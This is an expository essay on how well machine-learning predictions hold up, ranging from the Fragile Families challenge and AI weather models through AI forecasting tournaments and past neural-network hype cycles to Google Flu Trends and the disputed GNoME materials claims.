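Researchers in the Fragile Families study had followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, turned the data into a contest. They gave teams 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

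- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, meaning perseverance
- whether the family had been through an eviction
- the family's material hardship, such as going without food or medical care
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training

The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept the rest for scoring. The organisers received valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used modern machine learning.

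The organisers scored each entry by its R² on the held-out families. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the entry's total squared error to the total squared error from predicting the training average for everyone. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting that average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical miss, measured as a root mean squared error, is about 11% smaller than when predicting the average. At 0.05, it is less than 3% smaller.

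The organisers also built a baseline using ordinary regression on four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The baseline did almost as well as the best entries, which could use nearly 13,000 inputs. The teams tended to make similar predictions and to fail on the same families, so the choice of method made little difference.

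Researchers have offered three explanations. The data may lack information that matters, such as whether a teacher takes an interest in a struggling child, or may measure it badly. Chance events after age nine, such as a car accident or the closure of a local factory, may determine much of what happens by age 15. Or the teams may have had too few families to learn from. With almost 13,000 variables and only about 2,100 families for training, many variables would correlate with an outcome by luck.

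A better survey would help if information was missing, and more families would help if the sample was too small, but neither would make it possible to predict a car accident six years ahead. The contest's results could not distinguish between these explanations. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They found reasons to expect errors both because the survey had missed things and because a model can learn only so much from a limited sample.

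The too-little-data explanation appeals to people who work on deep learning. AI as Normal Technology says the field's central dogma is that a new learning problem needs only enough training examples, and objects that researchers formed this belief on problems such as chess and image recognition. Some later work supports the belief. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on registers covering the population of Denmark, and it beat simpler methods at predicting which adults would die within four years. But early death has well-recorded precursors, such as hospital diagnoses, and it is unclear how much a national register would improve forecasts of a teenager's grit. The safest reading of the challenge is that nobody had an accurate forecast of these outcomes from this data, and that an official who used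 the best entry to choose families for help would have gained very little over using four questions on a form.

### Weather forecasts

Machine learning has done much better with the weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind neural network trained on about four decades of global weather records. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as an input for the next step. It can produce a ten-day forecast this way in under a minute. It was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time tested.

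The European centre, whose forecasts many national weather services use, began running its own machine-learning model operationally in February 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, and kept its physics-based model running too. The American weather agency, NOAA, put machine-learning models into operation in December 2025. Forecasters at these centres could check the new models' accuracy themselves instead of relying on developers' claims, because they could run the old and new models side by side every day and compare both with the actual weather.

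The newer models still depend on physics. Their training records come from a physics-based model that fills the gaps between observations, and their forecasts usually start from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced in the same way. They can also fail on rare events, as in the broken-leg example. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) found that the European physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than leading neural networks did. A record-breaking event is, by definition, more extreme than anything in the training data for its location. A city planning for its worst heatwave therefore needs to check a neural network's scores for extremes rather than rely on its average score, which is enough when planning for ordinary rain.

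### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

Weather models learn from many examples of what they forecast, but entrants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities for events with few or no precedents, such as a certain company announcing a share offering by March. Until recently, the best entrants were people, some of them known as superforecasters because they repeatedly finish near the top. Most AI entrants are large language models with extra software that has them search for news, look up base rates and combine several estimates.

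Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares such systems with a team of professional forecasters. According to Metaculus (2026), the questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a system's training data. That removes an important source of leakage. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of the bot team, made up of the ten best bots, in each comparison so far:

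| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 41%, and −0.26 means they gave it about 49.9%.

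The bots showed no steady improvement through the middle of 2025, then almost caught up with the professionals within a year, so anyone who judged them by the 2025 results would now underrate them badly. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring season, when the teams shared 99 questions, the margin of error on the bots' score ran from −4.9 to 2.4. The difference was too small to detect, but that doesn't prove the teams were equal. In the summer, four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot.

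The summer results also varied with the choice of bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten. A customer who buys "AI forecasting" from an untested vendor therefore has no reason to expect results as good as those of the best ten.

#### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems. An AI won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the right answer for the longest time. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports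 that AI models took the top two places.

Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Winning one cup could be luck, particularly with so many entrants, but Hindustan Times reports that the same bot was also leading a separate AI-only contest, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

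The Cup is a weaker test of human ability than the contest with professionals. Metaculus opens it to forecasters "new and experienced" and offers a prize pool of $5,000. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a start-up in the Cup, compares wins like those in the Cup to exhibition results. A year earlier, he doubted that AI could compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks it is close. He thinks this is because people use judgment partly to avoid research they don't have time for. Preseen's system, by contrast, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

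#### The dispute over superforecasters

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. These questions are harder for an AI than the benchmark's others, which it can often answer by extending a data series.

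Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in 2024. They worked mostly alone and updated their predictions little, although working in teams is known to improve their results. The institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare new AI systems with them, and admits that this becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

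Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices. The institute had itself found that forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and stated in its written reasoning that it had relied on market trackers. That test covered just over a dozen decisions. Copying a good market is harmless if the user only wants an accurate probability for a question the market already covers, but it matters a great deal when a ministry asks about a risk that nobody is betting on.

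Good Judgment said that Metaculus's professionals had beaten the AI systems "by a large margin" in every competition, but this was no longer true in the spring or summer season.

#### What the tournaments leave out

Officials often want to know what will happen if they take a particular action, but most tournament questions are simply about what will happen, and they resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A good tournament score is therefore weak evidence that a system can reliably answer a question like "If we investigate this claimant, will she fall behind on her rent?"

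Long-range predictions are also hard to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes it returned 7%, with sensible reasons about the number of cold viruses and the cost of cleaning indoor air. Nobody can score that forecast for 14 years, and even then a single answer of 7% would reveal little about the system's accuracy.

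Profits are also evidence, but weaker than tournament scores. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. But Kalshi has so many traders that some would make very large gains by luck, and the losers have no reason to publicise their results.

A user's alternative to a machine prediction is often no expert forecast at all, so that is the right comparison. According to Hindustan Times, a superforecasters' report can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, a start-up, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A small charity that would otherwise guess can reasonably use the cheaper forecast, even if the best professionals are still slightly better. Rejecting it because it comes from a machine would leave the charity guessing.

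### Conditions for trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that experienced people's intuitions deserve trust only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had a long time to learn its regularities from feedback. The same conditions largely explain why machine predictions succeed for the weather but fail for teenagers' lives. Models usually need more cases to learn from than people do, and outsiders need published scores to find out how well a model has learned.

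| Forecast | Feedback | Stability of the process | Comparable past cases | Public scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather a few days ahead | Daily | Physics is fixed and climate shifts slowly | Decades of global records | Continuous |
| Tournament questions | Weeks or months | Varies by question | Few for each question | Every season |
| Missed court dates | Months, and only for released defendants | Changes with law and policing | Hundreds of thousands | Occasional studies |
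| Life outcomes at age 15 | Six years | Changes with schools, jobs and policy | About 2,100 families | One contest |

Tournament questions are a partial exception, since AI systems do well on them even though there are few close precedents. A language model is trained on text about many loosely similar events, so it can often produce a useful base rate even for a new question. The lack of precedents also matters less for judging the systems, because people can check their probabilities against the outcomes of a hundred unrelated questions.

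Public scoring doesn't make an outcome easier to predict. The Fragile Families entries did poorly in a careful public test. But without such a test, a weak model can come into wide use even where the other conditions look favourable. This happened with Epic's sepsis model, although it was built on plenty of past cases and hospitals could check its forecasts within days.

The clerk's model draws on 50,000 past claims and gets feedback within a year, at least on claims that nobody investigates. But if the government changes the income rules in April, every claim in the test set predates the change, so the office no longer knows whether the model or the clerk is more accurate on new claims.

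## What happened in earlier waves of enthusiasm for neural-network forecasts?

Since the 1950s, researchers have been promising machines that learn to recognise and predict. Many of the early promises came true decades late, and so did several things that sceptics had called impossible.

### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced at a press conference in Washington that it was funding the perceptron, a learning machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A few days later the paper ran another article, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*. An Oklahoma newspaper called the machine a Frankenstein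 monster.

The demonstration was much more modest. Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron on an IBM computer and showed it squares on the left or right side of a field. After 30 to 40 examples, it identified the side correctly in 97 of 100 trials. It compared how much the images overlapped rather than recognizing shapes, so it could not have told squares from triangles of the same size in random positions.

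Rosenblatt later complained about the press coverage, but he had made bold claims himself. He said that future perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, read handwriting, and, after one more difficult step, translate speech from one language into another. Ordinary phones can now do all of these things, using neural networks with far more units and data than Rosenblatt had.

The perceptron had only one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines cannot do. In the best-known example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, should switch on when exactly one input is 1. The unit switches on if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. But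 then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, so any weights that meet these conditions also switch the unit on when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off.

*Perceptrons*, published by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969, proved that single-layer neural networks cannot compute some simple functions. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no good way to train one. Many concluded that the whole approach was hopeless, and funding moved elsewhere. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this became the official reading because a rival approach to AI was gaining money and authority. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, researchers rewrote the history. The proof is still correct, but it never applied to networks with more trainable layers.

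### The first alchemy charge

In the rival approach, programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described this school as using logic and the neural-network school as using statistics. The brothers were criticizing the logic school when they compared AI with alchemy, although people now often repeat the comparison about neural networks.

The comparison with alchemy dates from a 1961 lecture series at MIT, where the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually do any task that people can. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) recounts that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart sent the organisers written remarks in reply. They said that researchers like McCarthy, like an alchemist trying to make gold, should accept the risk of remaining obscure until they succeeded. Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation,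 a research organisation, which then hired Hubert to evaluate its work on AI, according to Brey (2001).

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of quick success on easy tasks, followed by bold predictions and then stagnation. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, which encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. In AI, Herbert Simon and two colleagues announced a chess program in 1958, and other scholars soon praised machine chess, but in 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice. Government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in a decade, and the researchers mostly learned how complicated language is.

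Dreyfus was right about the state of the field, but his own forecasts also failed:

| Claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
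| Herbert Gelernter, 1960: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years | They had not done so by 1963 |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers can't translate natural language, except word by word | Machine translation was in everyday use by the 2010s |
| Dreyfus, 1965: programs can make only limited progress at chess and go | Deep Blue won in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading go player, in 2016 |

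Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program from MIT. His criticism of AI methods has held up better than his forecasts. He argued that hand-written rules could not capture how people use context, and he quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's idea of a computer that would work with patterns and vague similarities. Modern translation systems work roughly like that, but they are neural networks running on digital computers, which Dreyfus thought could not work that way.

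### The boom of the 1980s and 1990s

Neural networks came back in the 1980s, when researchers popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* reprints a February 1989 article that shows the mood. It reported that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks, and that a study by the US military's research agency had recommended spending $400 million on them over eight years. It said businesses could expect "computer loan officers and bond traders". The article also repeated a claim that a Stanford machine from the previous wave had predicted San Francisco's weather better than any weatherman, but gave no scores.

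Some products from this boom worked. Companies were already selling networks to read handwritten numbers on checks, and by 1998 a system from Bell Labs was reading several million checks a day. Reading checks was a labelling task with plenty of examples and a quick way to verify answers.

One sceptic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988), complained in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, that people were turning out business plans although neural networks had rarely got beyond computer simulations. He cited two old predictions that looked foolish. Edmund Berkeley had expected in 1949 that machines would become stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and a Stanford professor had supposedly predicted in 1962 that conversation in English would replace programming within a year.

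In 2025 Brooks reprinted the column and admitted that machines now do two of Berkeley's three jobs, and that people do get programs written by talking to neural networks. He had also reread the Bernard Widrow paper he thinks he was mocking, and concluded that he had exaggerated its claims. Widrow had written only that people would teach the machine instead of programming it. Brooks still thinks the predictions were unwarranted at the time, because they depended on decades of research that nobody could have foreseen. That seems fair, and an investor who believed them in 1962 would have lost money. But it would also have been wrong to take the column as proof that the predictions were silly.

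#### What careful comparisons found

Neural networks also attracted people who forecast sales, prices and demand. One advocate, Hoptroff, wrote in 1993 that software could automate the whole process for people who knew little about forecasting or neural networks. Chatfield (1993) asked in *Neural networks*, an editorial in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, whether the networks were a "forecasting breakthrough or passing fad". *Artificial neural network models for forecasting and decision making* (1994), a review in the same journal, found that some authors wanted networks to replace statistical methods, while others worried that people were overselling networks.

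Chatfield tested the method himself in the airline study with Faraway. They had 144 monthly totals of airline passengers, fitted networks to the first 132, and forecast the last 12. The software's default settings forced every output to lie between 0 and 1, which produced ridiculous forecasts. After fixing this, they trained one small network repeatedly from different random starting weights and got seven different solutions, any of which the software could have reported as the answer. They had to restart every model at least 50 times and keep the best fit.

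There were also few data points compared with the number of weights. A network with n inputs and h units in a single middle layer has (n + 2)h + 1 weights, so two inputs and two units give 9 weights. Using 13 inputs, enough to cover the past year plus one more month, and four units gives 61 weights, but only 119 months remain to fit after the first 13 are set aside as inputs. Such a network can easily learn random variation specific to those years. Faraway and Chatfield concluded that a good network needed a skilled analyst, although the advertising had promised to replace such analysts. They didn't conclude that networks were useless.

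*Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts* reports a more favorable result for networks. On series from an earlier public competition, they did significantly better than traditional methods on monthly and quarterly data. Experts had prepared the traditional forecasts, so these weren't a weak baseline. The difference was smaller in an example from Breiman (1995). The Mayo Clinic had used networks to tell healthy bones from diseased ones in images, with 95% accuracy on test data, and Breiman got 96% from a crude run of a decision-tree program.

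Adya and Collopy (1998), in *How effective are neural networks at forecasting and prediction?*, graded 48 studies of business forecasting from 1988 to 1994. Only 22 compared networks properly with alternatives and also either built the networks well or got good results despite flaws in them. Of those 22, 18 favoured networks. This selection rule is somewhat generous to networks, because it counts a flawed network that won but not one that lost. Journals may also have preferred to publish successes. Networks were probably more than a fad even then, but over half of the studies gave readers no good reason to think so.

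### The M competitions

A researcher who compares her favourite method with rivals can choose the data, the rivals and the measure. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has run a series of public competitions that remove most of these choices. In most of them, the organisers collect many time series, such as a factory's monthly output, and hide the end of each one. Entrants see the earlier values and forecast the hidden ones, and the organisers score everyone in the same way. One common score divides a method's average error by the average error of a naive forecast on the earlier data. The naive forecast repeats the last value, or the value from the same season a year earlier. A score of 0.8 means the method's average error is 20% smaller than the naive forecast's.

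Simple methods did well from the start. The standard one, exponential smoothing, keeps a running estimate s and updates it with each new value y:

new s = αy + (1 − α) × old s

In exponential smoothing, the constant α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to recent data. Extended versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern. The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series and published its results in 2000. A method closely related to exponential smoothing performed best, and the only neural network did not stand out.

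#### M4

The fourth competition, in 2018, had 100,000 time series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos reported in *The M4 Competition* that the six entries that used only machine learning did poorly. None beat a plain average of three exponential-smoothing methods, and only one beat a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. Critics of machine learning often cite this result but tend not to mention that the winning entry used a neural network. Slawek Smyl, an engineer at Uber, combined the network with exponential smoothing and was almost 10% more accurate than the plain average.

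Smyl's method estimated the level and seasonal pattern of each series separately but trained the network on many series at once. This helps with the problem in the airline study, because a single series may contain only a few dozen values, too few for a network, while thousands of series together contain plenty. The runner-up used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of several methods, most of them statistical, and also learned those weights from many series.

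#### M5 and M6

In the M5 competition, held in 2020, entrants forecast Walmart's sales for the next 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten stores, which made 42,840 series once totals for departments, stores and states were included. Entrants could also use prices and a calendar of holidays and other events. This time machine-learning methods did best. The winner, a student named YeonJun In, averaged several models made of decision trees, and his error was about 22% smaller than that of the best exponential-smoothing benchmark. His models were not neural networks, though neural networks also placed near the top.

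Better software partly explains the change from M4 to M5, but the data also differed. M4's series came from many unrelated sources, with no extra information. The Walmart products in M5 share holidays, customers and price changes, and a model can learn about these from all the products together. Even so, only 7.5% of M5's 5,507 teams beat the best benchmark, which used exponential smoothing.

The next competition, M6, set a task similar to that of the bond traders of 1989. It ran live for a year from early 2022, and 163 teams repeatedly forecast how 50 shares and 50 exchange-traded funds would rank by future return, and chose investments. Fewer than a third beat the simple benchmark on either task. When traders find a pattern in prices, they act on it, which tends to remove it, so a better algorithm may help much less here than in forecasting grocery sales.

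#### Models trained on many series in advance

Since 2023 several companies have released forecasting models trained in advance on large collections of time series. These models can forecast a new series without further training. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes Amazon's version. The model rescales the values of a series, rounds each to one of about 4,000 levels, and treats the levels as words. A language-model network then learns to predict the next "word" from the previous ones. By sampling many continuations, the model gives a range of possible futures as well as a single forecast.

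In 2024 the forecasting company Nixtla reported that averaging the forecasts of four statistical methods was about 10% more accurate than the neural-network model Chronos on more than 50,000 time series, mostly from the M competitions. Nixtla sells a rival model, so it had an interest in the result, but the comparison used public data and methods.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 100 forecasting tasks in *fev-bench* and found that the leading pre-trained models did much better overall than the statistical ones. By the end of 2025, pre-trained models from Amazon, Google, Datadog and others were competing for the top places on such benchmarks, and it was out of date to conclude from M4 that machine learning generally loses to simple statistical methods.

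Some caution is still reasonable, partly because Amazon researchers both wrote *fev-bench* and develop Chronos. The pre-trained models also have a new form of leakage, because a public test series, or another series that moves with it, may have been in the training data. GIFT-Eval, another benchmark, labels models whose training data overlap with its tests. A company considering one of these models in 2026 can avoid most of the leakage problem by comparing the model with exponential smoothing on the company's own sales from after the model's release. This takes little effort because the model needs no training.

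### Google Flu Trends

M4 and M5 scored forecasts on data that the organisers already held, and even the live M6 lasted only a year. Google Flu Trends shows what can happen to a well-tested model after years of use. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from Google searches. The official figures came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collects doctors' reports of the share of visits involving flu-like illness. These figures arrived one to two weeks late, while search data were available within a day. The system mostly estimated current flu levels, so it forecast the official figure rather than next month's flu.

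Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They started with the 50 million most common searches and tested how well each one alone tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. Then they ranked the searches and added up the best ones, and found that the top 45 together worked best. The final model was very simple:

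log-odds of a flu-related visit = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of a flu-related search

Here β₀ and β₁ are constants fitted to past data. The researchers tested the model on the 2007–08 season, which they had not used to build it, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

In spring 2009, months after Google Flu Trends launched, a new strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual flu season, and the model badly underestimated the first wave. Google revised the model that autumn, and it then began to overestimate. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the figure the CDC later reported.

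Lazer and colleagues also compared Google Flu Trends with a model that used only the CDC's delayed reports and the time of year. That model's average error was 36% smaller than Google's. So for much of this period, a health department would have done better to project from the CDC's older figures than to use Google's estimates.

The first of their two main explanations was that Google had picked its searches from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match by chance or because they were about winter. The developers knew of this risk, and had noticed that searches for high-school basketball also follow the flu season. Testing on a held-out season could not fully rule out the risk, because that season was also a winter, and a search that tracks winter would pass the test but fail in a spring pandemic.

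Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if no more people were ill. Google blamed heavy news coverage, which could have had the same effect. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, partly because Google never published the 45 searches. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

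Lazer and colleagues found that search data could still improve flu estimates, although people often cite this episode as proof that the data were useless. When they combined Google's estimates with the CDC's delayed reports, the average error was 52% smaller than with Google's estimates alone, and also smaller than with the reports alone. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a model that combined search data with CDC reports and was refitted every week as search habits changed. It was much more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Google had made its estimates without using the latest CDC reports as a baseline, and it hadn't corrected its model often enough.

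### The second alchemy charge

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the main annual conference on neural networks and told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. Dreyfus had made the comparison because he thought AI researchers were not getting results. Rahimi accepted the results but complained that nobody could explain them. He pointed out that alchemists had also made real advances in metalworking, glass and dyes. He thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photos but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

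One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a widely used technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the tendency of each layer's inputs to keep changing as earlier layers learn. Rahimi objected that researchers repeated this explanation without testing it. He and his co-author Ben Recht later described an engineer whose model's error rate jumped from under 25% to almost 100% because another team had changed how the software rounded numbers.

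Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, called the talk insulting and wrong. He replied that engineers often build things before anyone understands them, and that people had used steam engines before a theory of heat could explain them. He also feared the effect of such criticism, since researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade because no theory guaranteed that training would work, although in practice it often did.

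A later experiment supports both men. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues added noise that made the inputs to each layer shift more, and networks with batch normalisation still trained well. The popular explanation was therefore probably wrong, as Rahimi had suspected, but the technique worked.

LeCun's argument is enough reason to rely on a forecast as long as conditions stay the same, because people can test a model they don't understand. Rahimi's complaint matters when conditions change. Google's flu team could measure its model's accuracy in 2008, but without knowing why people made each search, it had little chance of predicting how a redesigned search page would affect it.

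LeCun's history also explains why some informed sceptics missed what came next. Cook (2016), in *The big deal about neural networks*, quotes the statisticians Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, who recall that their colleagues dismissed a neural network as just another nonlinear model. That description was accurate, but those colleagues didn't foresee how much larger the models could become. The airline study gave a manager in 1998 good reason not to buy a neural network for 132 months of data, but she couldn't have learned from it how a network would perform on 100,000 series. Rosenblatt's 1958 prediction about speech translation also proved right, but a manager who believed it would have waited more than 50 years for a product.

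## Who produces hype about machine prediction, and why does it last?

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. A claim about a predictive model usually starts with the researchers who built it. A press office, journalists and a sales team then each reword it before it reaches a buyer. Any of these people can make the claim stronger without saying anything they know to be false.

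### Researchers

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, describe a feedback loop that starts with researchers who expect too much. When such a researcher gets a poor result, she assumes she made a mistake and adjusts the model until the result improves. It may not occur to her that the outcome is hard to predict. She has little reason to look for mistakes in a good result, and if it is surprisingly good, she may conclude that the model has found patterns no human could have thought of.

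Researchers often check a disappointing result for errors but publish a good one without the same scrutiny. This habit inflates published results even if errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it. Suppose 100 teams model an outcome for which the true AUC is 0.65. Errors lower the figure to 0.55 for 20 teams and raise it to 0.75 for another 20. The teams with 0.55 find and fix their errors, while the teams with 0.75 publish. The published average is then 0.67, only slightly too high, but the best published figure is 0.75, so a careful newcomer who gets 0.65 appears to have failed. Kapoor and Narayanan have heard from frustrated researchers who could not publish sound work because it did not beat a flawed "state of the art".

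Nobody has measured how often researchers behave this way, and the account rests mostly on what Kapoor and Narayanan have seen and heard. But it fits their civil-war study, in which the four papers that claimed large gains for complex models were the four with leakage. They also cite evidence that corrections spread slowly. After a study fails to replicate, only 3% of the later articles that cite it also cite the failed attempt.

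Researchers can also exaggerate through their choice of words. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, object to technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings. One example is "reading comprehension", the name of a task in which a program answers questions about a passage. In one set of questions about news stories, 73% could be answered from a single sentence, only 2% required more than one, and the rest were ambiguous or faulty. A program could therefore do well on "reading comprehension" without following a story. The name is less misleading now that language models can do much more with a text, but it exaggerated what programs could do when researchers adopted it.

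Lipton and Steinhardt make a similar complaint about describing a program's skill at classifying skin cancer as "dermatologist-level". The program did well on images like those it had trained on, but a dermatologist has to deal with whatever cases patients bring in. The term "generalization" can also mislead outsiders, who may think it means that a model will work in another hospital when a specialist may mean only that it did well on held-out data.

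Lipton and Steinhardt included examples of bad habits from their own papers. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to find them convincing. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that such incentives, the field's rapid growth and a shortage of experienced reviewers explain the bad habits, but they call this speculation.

### The AI-discovered materials

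In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its neural network GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. GNoME had learned from physics calculations to predict whether an arrangement of atoms would be stable, meaning it would not break down into lower-energy compounds. DeepMind used it to screen a huge number of candidates, checked the promising ones with further physics calculations, and added the results to the training data. DeepMind identified about 380,000 of the crystals as the most stable.

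DeepMind's own announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), called these crystals a discovery "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge", although nobody had made most of them. Journalists covered the announcement differently. Reuters' *Google DeepMind AI reveals potential for thousands of new materials* (2023) said that the company had used AI to "predict" structures and called the designs "hypothetical". The headline of TechRadar's *Google's AI powerhouse finds millions of new crystals* said that the crystals "could change the fate of humanity forever".

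#### The criticism of GNoME

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined 250 of the crystals and then ten more drawn at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, realistic and useful all at once. For each of the ten, they identified a known crystal with a matching structure. More than 18,000 entries contained radioactive elements, such as actinium, that are too scarce for practical use.

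Their main objection was that many predicted crystals have two very similar metals in separate, regular positions, when in a real furnace those atoms would probably mix at random. The disordered product would then be a variant of a compound that chemists already know. The physics calculations don't account for this mixing because they describe crystals at absolute zero, where there is no heat to cause it. The two most common types of symmetry among known crystals occur in about 16% of them but in just over 2% of GNoME's predictions, which is one sign of the problem. Another group later used a model trained on measured crystals to estimate that 80% to 84% of the 380,000 would be disordered, Nature reported in 2025.

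In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper. It has pointed out that other laboratories independently made more than 700 of the predicted crystals. This shows that some of the predictions are right, but it doesn't give a success rate, because chemists chose what to make for their own reasons and nobody counted the failures. Cubuk, who has since left DeepMind to found a materials company, accepted in Nature that many of the structures would turn out to be disordered. He described GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating, which is a much weaker claim than the one about 800 years of knowledge.

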